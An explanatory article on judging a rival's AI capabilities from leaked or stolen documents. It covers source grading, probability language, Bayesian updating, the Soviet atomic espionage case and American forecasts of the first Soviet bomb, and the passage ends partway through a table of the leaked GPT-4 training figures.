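# Estimating a rival's AI capabilities from leaked or stolen material

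## What leaked documents can and cannot say about a rival's AI

Governments, companies and independent researchers sometimes need to know how far a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced when the rival keeps this secret. Part of their evidence is leaked material, meaning documents, data or code that left their owner's control without authority. An insider may have disclosed it, a thief may have taken it, or an employee may have left it on an open server. Estimating AI capabilities from such material is a form of technical intelligence, the study of foreign weapons and science. The analyst has to confirm that the material is genuine, find out when and for whom its author wrote it, estimate the rival's capabilities from its contents, and check the estimate against other evidence.

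Sometimes an analyst has a rival's papers and wants to know how strong the rival is. At other times the rival has stolen papers, and the analyst, usually on the victim's side, wants to know how much the rival learned from them. In both cases the analyst is estimating capability, which is what a system or an organisation can do now. Leaked papers are often about budgets, plans or products on the market instead, which are related to capability, sometimes closely, but are not the same thing.

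### Five levels of evidence

A document about AI can describe resources, a trained model, measured performance, systems in use, or effects. To see how much these levels differ, suppose an outside analyst obtains papers from a foreign laboratory one at a time.

A leaked invoice for 20,000 AI chips is evidence of a laboratory's resources, which also include electric power, training data and staff. It does not establish that the laboratory has trained anything, because the chips may be in storage, running an older model for customers, or rented to another firm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study of how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty, treats locating the chips and finding out what they compute as separate problems. Scher and Thiergart think that if a determined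 state wanted to hide a training run, inspectors would probably have trouble recognising it from outward signs such as power consumption. An analyst with only an invoice has less access than those inspectors would. Chip counts can also lead an analyst to underestimate a rival. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which splits one training run across several sites, so the number of chips at one data centre may understate what its owner can train.

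Next the analyst gets the log of a finished training run, which records the training compute, or the number of arithmetic operations used (counted in FLOP). If the log is genuine, it shows that a trained model exists, but not how good the model is. Another laboratory could use the same compute on badly filtered data and get a much weaker model, or use a better training method and get a stronger one. The log is therefore only rough evidence of what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy" for the risk that a system poses.

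A table of test scores would be evidence of measured performance, which is as close to capability itself as any document comes. It can still mislead if staff tested a different version of the model from the one in the log, if the training data included the test questions, or if the table's author kept only the good results. Scher and Thiergart count making sure that the right model is being tested among the main difficulties even for inspectors with official access, and in 2024 they considered the science of evaluation to be at an early stage. An accurate score also doesn't show that anyone uses the model. The laboratory might find its best model so expensive to run that only thirty of its own researchers have access.

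AI systems in use leave records such as contracts, user counts and server bills. If the analyst finds a contract under which the laboratory supplies a translation system to a foreign ministry, along with an installation receipt and a year of usage bills, these show that the system is in use. They don't show its effects, such as whether the diplomats work faster or negotiate better. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) make a similar distinction at the scale of states. Their scenario of an American national AI project treats keeping ahead of other countries and converting better AI into a decisive advantage as separate challenges. They also list how to measure the American lead among their open research questions, which is a reason for caution when someone estimates a lead in months from a single document.

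Inferring resources from a system's performance is safer than the reverse. If a system performs well in use, somebody must have had the resources to train its model, though it may have been another firm whose model the laboratory rented or copied.

Analysts still infer capability from resources, because the documents they most want seldom leak. Each step of the inference needs an assumption. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to keep source information, assumptions and judgements clearly separate, and to explain what follows for a judgement if an assumption proves wrong. In the case of the invoice, the information is the purchase of 20,000 chips. An analyst might assume that all of them are used for one training run, and then judge that the laboratory is building a frontier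 model, one of the most capable in existence. If only a quarter of the chips are used for that run, the judgement may be wrong even though the invoice is genuine.

### Grading the source and the claim

How far to trust a paper is a separate question from what level it describes. Armies and intelligence services grade reports with a two-part system that dates back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War. A letter from A to F rates the source's reliability, based on its past record, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the information's credibility, based on how well the claim fits independent knowledge. A B2 report comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. Graders are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately, since a good source can pass on a mistake and a habitual liar can tell the truth.

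In the NATO definitions of 2003, which Valentina Dragos posted to an online working-group forum, an A source is "tried and trusted", while a B source has succeeded in the past but leaves some doubt. Both grades require a track record, which an anonymous leaker doesn't have. Such a leak therefore starts at F, "reliability cannot be judged". F isn't a worse grade than E, because it only records a lack of information about the source.

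When a source has no track record, the analyst has to judge a leaked document mostly by the other factors that ODNI wants analysts to describe. These include the source's access, motivation, expertise and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deliberate deception. An engineer who kept a training log for colleagues was in a position to know the figures and had little reason to inflate them, whereas a manager who wrote to investors may have known the same figures but had a strong reason to inflate them. The addressee can therefore matter as much as the author. Provenance can matter as much too, because anyone who handled the document before it reached the analyst could have altered it or held part of it back.

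Experiments give little reason to trust the grades as measurements. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gave written tasks to 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course and repeated them two weeks later. In one task, the captains estimated the probability that a report was true from only its letter or only its number. The table shows the labels and the average answers.

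| Source reliability | Average probability | Information credibility | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 0.86 | 1: confirmed by other sources | 0.93 |
| B: usually reliable | 0.73 | 2: probably true | 0.79 |
| C: fairly reliable | 0.57 | 3: possibly true | 0.61 |
| D: not usually reliable | 0.36 | 4: doubtfully true | 0.38 |
| E: unreliable | 0.18 | 5: improbable | 0.21 |
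| F: cannot be judged | none | 6: cannot be judged | none |

The individual captains disagreed widely, although the averages look orderly. One took "fairly reliable" to mean 0.40 and another took it to mean 0.80, while figures for "probably true" ranged from 0.53 to 0.90. Each captain's own answers were fairly consistent, so most of the disagreement came from captains interpreting the same words differently.

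Only 10 of the 37 captains treated the letter and the number as independent, as the Army's field manual instructed. The others expected the two to move together, so that a C source would most often provide claims rated 3. Samet had the captains imagine two reports that named different camps as the target of an enemy attack, one with the better letter and the other with the better number. They followed the report with the better number in 72% of choices in the first session and 78% in the second. On average, they gave an improbable claim from a completely reliable source (A5) a probability of 0.38, and a confirmed claim from an unreliable source (E1) a probability of 0.75.

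Samet also recounts earlier Army research on how officers assign the grades. In a field exercise, 74% of all ratings were B2. In a follow-up, officers on a course departed from their school's answer about 15% of the time for the letter and 49% of the time for the number, and a flow chart meant to guide them did not help. This research is old, and Samet's own sample was small, with 16 captains who had never used the scales before the course. But a scale that gives three quarters of reports the same grade does not sort them very well, however skilled its users, so a reader who sees "B2" on a report about a rival's model learns more from the reasons behind the grade than from the grade itself. Samet proposed replacing the scale with a single number for the likelihood that a report is true.

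### Probability words and confidence

An analyst must pass on a judgement to people who will never see the material behind it. Words such as "probably" mean different things to different readers, just as the grades do. To address this, ODNI's standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts who state a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms, in which each term corresponds to a fixed range of probabilities.

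| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale excludes 0 and 100%, and some of its steps are wide: "likely" covers everything from slightly better than even odds to 80%. Analysts also don't always follow the directive. A former practitioner recalled in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he had written or edited used the framework, which he found restrictive and cumbersome. Compliance is hard to check, too. For the paper *Better Together*, fifteen raters applied criteria drawn from the directive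 to 64 analytical reports on hypothetical problems. Individual ratings were unreliable, but pooled ratings had good to excellent reliability, and *Better Together* recommends using at least three raters.

Confidence describes how well supported an estimate is, which is separate from how probable the event or fact is. According to ODNI, confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. A person can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence, because everyone understands coins. An analyst may put the chance that a rival has trained a certain model at 50% with low confidence, because the whole estimate depends on one memo of unknown origin and the next document could change it substantially. ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that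 readers do not confuse the two.

Probability and confidence cannot be separated completely. NIU (2024), a research note from the US National Intelligence University with information up to April 2019, gives an example with two imaginary countries. An analyst could plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence in this judgement. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low, because "almost certainly" means a probability above 95%, which weak evidence cannot support.

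According to the same note, the confusion arose after a 2007 version of the directive required analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the term. Most agencies used high, moderate and low, but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first; some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. In 2013, after senior readers complained, a deputy director of national intelligence told analysts to state probability and confidence separately. That guidance entered the directive in 2015, but by NIU's account the disagreement continued. The note also describes what looks like a habit of defaulting to "moderate". "Moderate confidence" in an assessment of a foreign laboratory is therefore nearly uninformative unless the analyst explains what it depends on.

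### How far one memo should move an estimate

Neither the grades nor the probability words give the analyst a way to combine a new document with what he or she already believed. Bayes' rule does. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 doesn't change the claim's probability.

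In the earlier example, the claim is that the invented laboratory has trained a model as good as the best American one. Before any leak, the analyst gives this a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then an internal memo turns up in which a manager reports that the model exists. The analyst estimates that such a memo would reach outsiders with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.15 if it were false, since a manager might exaggerate or someone might forge a memo. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.15, or 4. Multiplying the original odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 4, or a probability of 50%, which ODNI calls a roughly even chance.

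Colleagues who agree entirely about the memo can still disagree about the laboratory because they started from different probabilities. One who began at 5% would arrive at about 17% after reading it, and one who began at 50% would arrive at 80%. Users of the two-part grade can also count the same doubt twice, because information credibility already reflects how well a claim fits existing knowledge. This happens when an analyst starts from a low prior probability and then also shrinks the likelihood ratio because the claim "seems improbable."

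Suppose a second memo makes the same claim. If its author knew the facts independently, and the same two probabilities apply, the ratio is again 4 and the probability rises to 80%. If the second author only copied the first, the second memo would exist whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. In-between cases are common. If the second author had read the first memo but also knew something about the project, the second memo might have a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability of the claim rises to 60%.

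Copying is most misleading at grade 1 of the credibility scale, "confirmed by other sources", because copies can pass for independent confirmation. Ten news reports based on one memo count as one source. Samet questioned what the grade meant when a few sources confirm each other by repeating the same highly improbable item. Analysts can check for copying by tracing each report back to the people who had direct knowledge, and by looking for shared peculiarities, such as an identical mistake in a date or the same oddly rounded figure.

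The other common distortion is the selection effect. Some documents are more likely than others to be written, kept, stolen or published, and striking ones have an advantage at most of these stages. Few people would risk a job to leak a memo about a model that is slightly behind schedule. The 0.15 in the example does not account for this effect. If false but striking memos leak more often, so that the probability of seeing one when the claim is false is 0.4, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5. The first memo then raises the estimate from 20% to only 27%, which is "unlikely" on ODNI's scale.

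The absence of a leak is also evidence, though weaker. On the original figures, the chance of seeing no memo is 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false, so a period without any leak would lower the estimate from 20% to about 11%. This holds only if the analyst had some chance of seeing the memo.

Numbers like 0.6 and 0.15 are judgements rather than measurements, so reporting the answer to the nearest percent overstates its precision. The arithmetic is useful because it shows which judgement the conclusion depends on. With leaked material, this is very often the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. To estimate it, the analyst must consider how a false claim could have produced the document, which might be a boast to win a budget, a plan that a later reader took for a result, a forgery or a deliberate plant. One structured method for this is the analysis of competing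 hypotheses, which compares each item of evidence with every explanation under consideration. If the analyst cannot choose between 0.15 and 0.4, the probability that the claim in the example is true should be given as a range, from about a quarter to a half.

### From theft to use

When the rival has obtained the material, the analyst needs to know what the rival can do now that it could not do before. A theft gives the rival a new capability only after four steps: access, possession, understanding and application.

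Access means the thief reached where the material was kept, and the usual evidence is login records and door logs. Possession means the thief left with a usable copy, which investigators may be able to infer from the volume of outgoing data or from finding the copy. A victim may be certain of the access without knowing whether the thief took any files.

Whether a recipient understands the material is harder to observe than whether it has it. Design papers tend to record the choices that were made and omit the alternatives that were tried and abandoned, so a recipient may hold every page and still not know which details matter. The follow-up questions its officers put to a spy, its engineers' notes, and the errors they caught in the stolen text are evidence of understanding. Application means that the recipient built or ran something with the material, which requires chips, factories and trained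 people that the theft did not supply. An unusual design choice that reappears in the recipient's product is a good sign of application, and a reappearing mistake is a stronger sign.

How hard the steps are depends on the material. A thief with all of a model's trained parameters can run the model with little understanding of how it was trained, much as people run software they could not have written. Training a successor takes far more understanding. A thief with a chip design may have trouble manufacturing the chip. A single sentence that identifies a working method can be quick to apply, because the recipient doesn't have to search through methods that fail.

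Each step is uncertain even when the previous one is certain, so the probability of completing all four is found by multiplying. Suppose that investigators put access at 90%, possession given access at 80%, understanding given possession at 50%, and application given understanding at 50%. The probability that the recipient completed all four steps is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 18%. A headline that hackers broke into the laboratory would very likely be true, but it would be very unlikely, on ODNI's scale, that the rival has built something from what they took. Even if the rival has applied the material, the size of its gain is still uncertain. If its own engineers would have found the same design within three months, it has gained three months at most.

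## How Moscow read the stolen atomic bomb papers, and what Washington missed

The Soviet atomic bomb project went through all four steps from access to application, and opened archives show roughly when. During the Second World War, Soviet agents in Britain and the United States sent Moscow thousands of pages about the Allied bomb effort, which largely became the American Manhattan Project. The physicist Igor Kurchatov read the papers and told the Soviet government how valuable they were. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that its scientists had copied from an American design. American analysts, who knew little about the theft, had judged mid-1953 the most probable date.

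The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, the successor to the KGB, released a collection of the Soviet papers to a history-of-science journal in 1992. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) suggests that the service wanted to repair its reputation after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991. If so, it probably chose papers that made its spies look valuable. Two of the documents described the American bomb in such detail that Russian officials ordered the journal issue recalled, but complete copies were later found in several university libraries.

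Many of the same documents are reprinted in *Special Tasks*, the memoir of the Soviet spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov, and they deserve more trust than the story around them. In it, Sudoplatov also accuses Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, three leading physicists on the American side, of helping Soviet intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Spies* (1994) objected that the only support for the charge was the Sudoplatovs' confused and contradictory testimony.

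### When the papers were written, received and read

A stolen paper has at least three dates: when it was written, when the thief's side received it, and when someone who could understand it read it. In the first Soviet case, these dates were far apart. In July 1941, a British government committee code-named MAUD finished its report on the feasibility of a uranium bomb. According to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), classified material about such work began to reach the Soviet Union that autumn. Kurchatov started to read it only in the autumn of 1942, and on 27 November he sent an analysis to Vyacheslav Molotov, the minister who oversaw the atomic work.

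Moscow had the papers for about a year without understanding them well, partly because of the German invasion. The papers still had an effect before any physicist had studied them closely. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet leaders had assumed nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future, until the secret reports changed their minds. On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, ordered uranium research to resume.

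Not much followed at first. The Wilson Center's *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), a progress report from February, lists a new laboratory in Kazan under Kurchatov, but only a draft design for the isotope-separation apparatus that the decree had required by 1 January. Kurchatov's next laboratory, in Moscow, had about 100 people in 1944, including support staff.

The stolen material grew much faster than the laboratory. On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov told Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, that he had spent a month on a preliminary study of 3,000 new pages. He wrote that they showed an unprecedented concentration of scientists and engineers abroad, while the position at home was "completely unsatisfactory", above all in raw materials and isotope separation. His estimate of the rival was sound, although it also served his interests as a director who wanted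 more money and staff.

The same day, Beria ordered his intelligence service to obtain fuller information. Its chief, Vsevolod Merkulov, opened his reply, which the Wilson Center has translated, with the service's past successes and named Oppenheimer as an early informant. Merkulov had a strong motive to exaggerate what his service already provided, because his superior had just demanded more. Working from notes on KGB files, John Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev concluded in *Spies* (2009) that Oppenheimer had not been a Soviet spy.

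### Kurchatov's reviews of 1943

On 7 March 1943, Kurchatov wrote his first long review for Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy premier who supervised the uranium work. The review dealt with British research, and its published text shows that he sorted the claims one by one. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) follows the review closely.

He was enthusiastic about the papers overall. He thought they would let Soviet physicists skip laborious early stages, and they suggested that the problem would take much less time to solve than colleagues without foreign information believed.

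The papers' account of isotope separation surprised Kurchatov. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily, and a uranium bomb needs it concentrated. Soviet physicists favoured the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms collect at the outside. The British preferred gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force the gas through membranes with tiny holes and the lighter molecules pass slightly faster. Kurchatov kept the centrifuge in the Soviet plan and added diffusion, which let him act on the British claim with little commitment before he could check it.

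Kurchatov also took seriously a British claim that a chain reaction would run in ordinary uranium mixed with heavy water, a form of water that slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. Two physicists who had fled France, Hans von Halban and Lev Kowarski, had tested this with about 180 kilograms of heavy water. The Soviet Union had only a few kilograms, so Kurchatov could not repeat the experiment, and he asked what later work had shown.

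Kurchatov could compare another part of the papers with earlier Soviet work. The British proposed to set off a bomb by driving two pieces of uranium together at high speed. Georgy Flerov, a former student of Kurchatov's, had already suggested a similar method and calculated the speed, and his result agreed well with the British one.

Kurchatov found some of the British conclusions doubtful or poorly supported. He attributed this to the British scientists, not to the information. Many readers of leaked documents miss this distinction. A genuine paper can contain bad physics, and its errors are evidence of how far the rival has got.

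Kurchatov's second review, of 22 March, began from a few fragmentary remarks in the papers suggesting that a reactor's products might replace uranium-235 as bomb material. He went back to articles that American physicists had published in *Physical Review* before wartime secrecy set in, and worked out what that material could be. Uranium-238, the common form, absorbs neutrons in a reactor and turns into a new element, number 94, now called plutonium. If plutonium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, a country could make a bomb without separating isotopes, which is much harder than chemically extracting one element from another.

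The stolen papers lacked the measurements that would settle this. Kurchatov therefore requested intelligence on American work, asking specifically whether slow or fast neutrons split element 94 (plutonium), how readily they did so, whether it also split spontaneously, and how it changed over time. He told Pervukhin that nobody in the Soviet Union had yet worked on such elements. An American who had intercepted this list would have learned that in March 1943 Kurchatov understood why plutonium mattered but had no measurements of it.

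By July he was reviewing a list of more than 200 American papers, many of them on plutonium and enriched uranium, and he stressed their value. From that summer on, he mainly reviewed American work, and the gaps he identified became assignments for the spies.

### The fear of planted papers

Beria suspected that the papers were disinformation that would lead Soviet scientists to waste scarce metal, power and people on methods that did not work. Anatoly Yatskov, an intelligence officer who handled atomic material in New York, recalled Beria threatening to throw those responsible into the cellars if this proved true. Kurchatov also raised the possibility in the March review. The papers seemed to him to reflect the true state of British research, but he added that the Soviet Union lacked the equipment to check many of the important claims.

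A partial check is weak evidence because someone who plants a document will try to make it accurate wherever the recipient can test it and false where the recipient can't. The match with Flerov's calculation therefore made a crude forgery unlikely but did little to rule out a careful one. The quantity and coherence of the material gave Kurchatov better evidence. A forger would have had to invent hundreds of mutually consistent research reports, and a single wrong constant might have exposed them all.

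Moscow could also check one spy's report against another's. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American, both reported from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and neither knew that the other was a spy. Both described implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. If either man had been inventing details or passing on planted information, their accounts would probably have differed. But because they worked in the same laboratory and heard many of the same results, their agreement was strong evidence of what Los Alamos scientists believed and much weaker evidence that those beliefs were correct.

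Only repeating the measurements could settle that. Kurchatov often gave colleagues a problem without telling them that he had seen a foreign answer. When Soviet intelligence sent him material on implosion in the spring of 1945, he had to ask permission to show part of it to Yuli Khariton, who would soon lead the bomb design. The secrecy slowed the work but made the checks better, because a physicist who hasn't seen the expected number can't be influenced by it. Kovalchuk and colleagues even say that the intelligence would have been useless without the Soviet calculations and proofs.

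Repeating the work can show that a document is wrong without showing why. In August 1941, while Kurchatov was helping to protect Soviet ships from magnetic mines at Sevastopol, British naval officers arrived with equipment and instruction manuals. According to a Soviet recollection that Kovalchuk and colleagues reprint, the manuals contained major errors. For practical purposes, the Soviet side didn't need to know whether these were deliberate, and according to the recollection it never found out.

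Kurchatov's team needed a reactor for the biggest check on the stolen papers. They started the first Soviet one, called F-1, on 25 December 1946, nearly four years after his March review. The leadership chose caution for the bomb itself. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov confirmed in a 1993 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that the 1949 device copied the American plutonium bomb because that design was known to work. A Soviet design tested in 1951 weighed about half as much and was about twice as powerful.

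### How much time the papers saved

A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least eighteen months. Burr (2009), in an annotated collection of declassified records for the National Security Archive, puts the gain at "a year or two" and cites Holloway, who thought the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate it at about a year. They work at the institute Kurchatov founded, which has a reason to credit the physicists. Russian intelligence also has a reason to credit its agents.

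These figures are close together, but nobody can measure what they estimate, and they depend on assumptions about what the Soviet Union would have known without spies. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb's materials. Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb worked. If espionage gets credit only for what Moscow could not have learned from the report and the bombing, its contribution after 1945 was limited to design details and warnings about dead ends. Its effect before 1945 may have been larger, because the Soviet project might have started years later without the secret reports.

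Secret papers can also get more credit than they deserve. The journal article *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* says that an operation in November 1945 obtained information still missing for the bomb. That month a Soviet physicist, Yakov Terletsky, took a list of technical questions to Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Bohr's recorded answers contain little that was not in the public Smyth Report, so the article's claim is hard to accept.

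Uranium may have mattered more than any document. When Kurchatov's Moscow laboratory began work, it had 20 kilograms of the metal, and in July 1943 he asked for 100 tons. In 1945 Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and Kurchatov later told Khariton that the find had saved about a year. The Soviets could not have built a bomb from design papers until they had enough uranium to fill a reactor, so the time saved on design can't simply be added to the time saved on ore.

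In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued more generally that stolen papers are of limited use without tacit knowledge. This is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to cast a brittle metal without cracks or when to distrust an instrument. If documents were enough, a country with the finished design should build its bomb much faster than the inventors did. The United States took about three years from the creation of the Manhattan Project to its first test. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description of the device, but still took four years from August 1945, when Stalin gave the project top priority. Britain, whose own scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took more than five years after deciding in January 1947 to build a bomb.

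The comparison supports the argument but does not prove it. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and had just lost much of its industry in the war, and either could have caused the delay even if skill had been no obstacle. Specific technical problems are better evidence. The first plutonium-producing reactor started in June 1948, and corroded aluminium tubes forced a long shutdown early in 1949. Its operators had not learned how to prevent this from any stolen drawing. The Soviet Union also obtained tacit knowledge by taking the people who had it. CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* recounts that Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for Germany, left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues in 1945, after American bombers had destroyed his company's plant to keep it out of Soviet hands.

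### What Washington expected

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress it would take twenty years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). Many scientists predicted 1952, and some predicted 1970.

The official estimates came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and later from a committee of several agencies. The table follows Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) and Burr's summary of the last estimate.

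| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | not given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | not given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used one method only | mid-1953 |

The analysts acknowledged their uncertainty. The 1946 estimate called any ten-year forecast of Soviet production "educated guesswork", and the 1948 memorandum, in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, says the project's exact status remained impossible to determine. Yet the analysts made their dates more precise without much new evidence. They replaced the broad range of 1946, whose early end was only months off, with a single year that was wrong.

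The last version was the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project*, dated 1 July 1949. Marginal Revolution reports that only the Air Force got the date right, but the Air Force also sat on this committee, and its intelligence directorate circulated the estimate. ORE repeated the 1953 date on 24 August, five days before the test, and again on 20 September, when American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion and other parts of the government were analysing it.

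President Truman announced the test on 23 September. In October Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that the estimate had been off by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, which he had called only "remotely possible" in a 1948 memorandum. Measured from the memorandum's most probable date, which the committee's chairman read aloud at the same hearing, the error was about three years and ten months.

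### Ore, calcium and graphite

Soviet security hid almost all direct evidence, so Western analysts inferred capability from resources, relying most on uranium ore. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade deposits, where the ore was at least half uranium. Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, but Western analysts had no direct evidence of them, and prewar geological surveys had seemed to settle how much ore the Soviets had.

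They had a chance to notice in December 1946, when a German chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January the quantity had reached 30 tons a month. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year, partly because Americans used magnesium to extract uranium metal from its ore, where the Soviets planned to use calcium. So much calcium of such purity had no plausible use outside a nuclear programme. Shipping papers then showed three rail cars bound for Elektrostal, the town near Moscow where Riehl's team was making uranium, and old aerial photographs of the plant supported the production figures.

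Analysts calculated that this calcium could yield as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The June 1947 report acknowledged that the figures pointed to two large plutonium-producing reactors, but set them aside because a project of that size would need more ore than analysts thought the Soviets had. It concluded that the programme was going badly. The analysts could instead have taken the calcium as evidence that their ore estimates were too low. In Bayesian terms, their prior belief about ore was so strong that the calcium evidence hardly changed it, despite its very high likelihood ratio. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the ore estimates had been based entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data.

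In fairness to the American analysts, the other evidence was mixed. The 1948 memorandum mentions a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That may well have been true, but Stalin could be dissatisfied with a project that was still years ahead of the American forecast.

By July 1949, ore still limited how many bombs the Soviets could make, but it should no longer have determined the estimated date of the first one. In a State Department memorandum that accompanied the estimate, the official R. Gordon Arneson put accumulated Soviet stocks at 1,325 to 2,150 tons of uranium oxide, with the lower figure more probable. The first Soviet production reactor held roughly 150 tons of uranium, so even the lower figure was several times what one reactor needed. Arneson gave reasons for the dates mid-1950 and mid-1951 but none for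 mid-1953, which looks like it was carried over from the year before.

He also badly misjudged future supplies, expecting the Soviets to exhaust the uranium of Saxony, in eastern Germany, in about one year. Mines in Saxony and neighbouring Thuringia kept producing it until 1990.

The mid-1951 estimate shows how a true report can mislead. American intelligence had what Arneson called definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. If the Soviets made plutonium only in heavy-water reactors, they would not have enough heavy water for a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson added that there were "not even low grade rumors" of graphite pure enough for the alternative type of reactor, though he would not rule it out. But Kurchatov had been working on a graphite reactor since 1943, and the plutonium in the first Soviet bomb came from one. The absence of rumours meant very little, since CIA field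 reports had said by March 1948 that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union.

Groves and others also underrated Soviet scientists and engineers, although evidence of their ability was publicly available. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes how Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation later reconstructed much of the early Soviet nuclear research from Russian journals that had sat almost untouched in the Library of Congress.

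### How much of the error the theft explains

The stolen papers are commonly estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If that is right, the first test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without them, and the official forecast would still have been about two to three years too late. On these figures, the theft accounts for between a quarter and a half of the 46-month error, and the rest came from mistakes about the Soviet programme itself.

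A full list of the stolen papers might not have changed Washington's forecast date for the Soviet bomb much while its analysts believed the ore figures. Steury reports that the analysts had considered espionage and decided that the shortage of good ore cancelled any advantage from it. In July 1950, months after a British court had sent Fuchs to prison, they still reported that Moscow had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

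Steury also blames the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, because it didn't allow for espionage, German help or the knowledge that a bomb was possible. The dates suggest that the starting point caused more of the error than the timetable did. In June 1947 ORE assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage of the first American reactor, which started on 2 December 1942. The first American bomb test followed about 31 months later, and 31 months from June 1947 gives January 1950, the report's "absolute lower limit". But the Soviet reactor F-1 had started in December 1946. From that date, the American pace gives early August 1949, three weeks before the actual Soviet test.

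The match is partly luck, because the stolen design sped the Soviets up while ore shortages and war damage slowed them down. Still, one correct fact about F-1 would have improved the forecast more than the list of papers in Kurchatov's safe would have.

The surprise soon led American intelligence to overestimate Soviet capabilities. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence credited the Soviets with the ability to deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States and return. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951. Later American overestimates included the missile gap.

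## The leaked training figures for GPT-4: from fragments to a compute estimate

American analysts could not see the Soviet bomb project, so they estimated it from uranium ore. Outsiders often estimate a secretive AI laboratory's capabilities from training compute for the same reason. The best-known case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 while keeping its design secret. That July, Patel and Wong (2023) published a set of figures for the model in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. OpenAI has not confirmed the figures, and newer models have long overtaken GPT-4, but the figures are complete enough to estimate its training compute from.

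Patel and Wong wrote that the information came "from many sources" but named none. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), they put the figures behind a paywall, and copies were circulating on Twitter and Pastebin within a day. Many readers therefore saw an unauthorised copy of the article.

| Quantity | Figure given by Patel and Wong |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion |
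| Active parameters | about 280 billion |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion |
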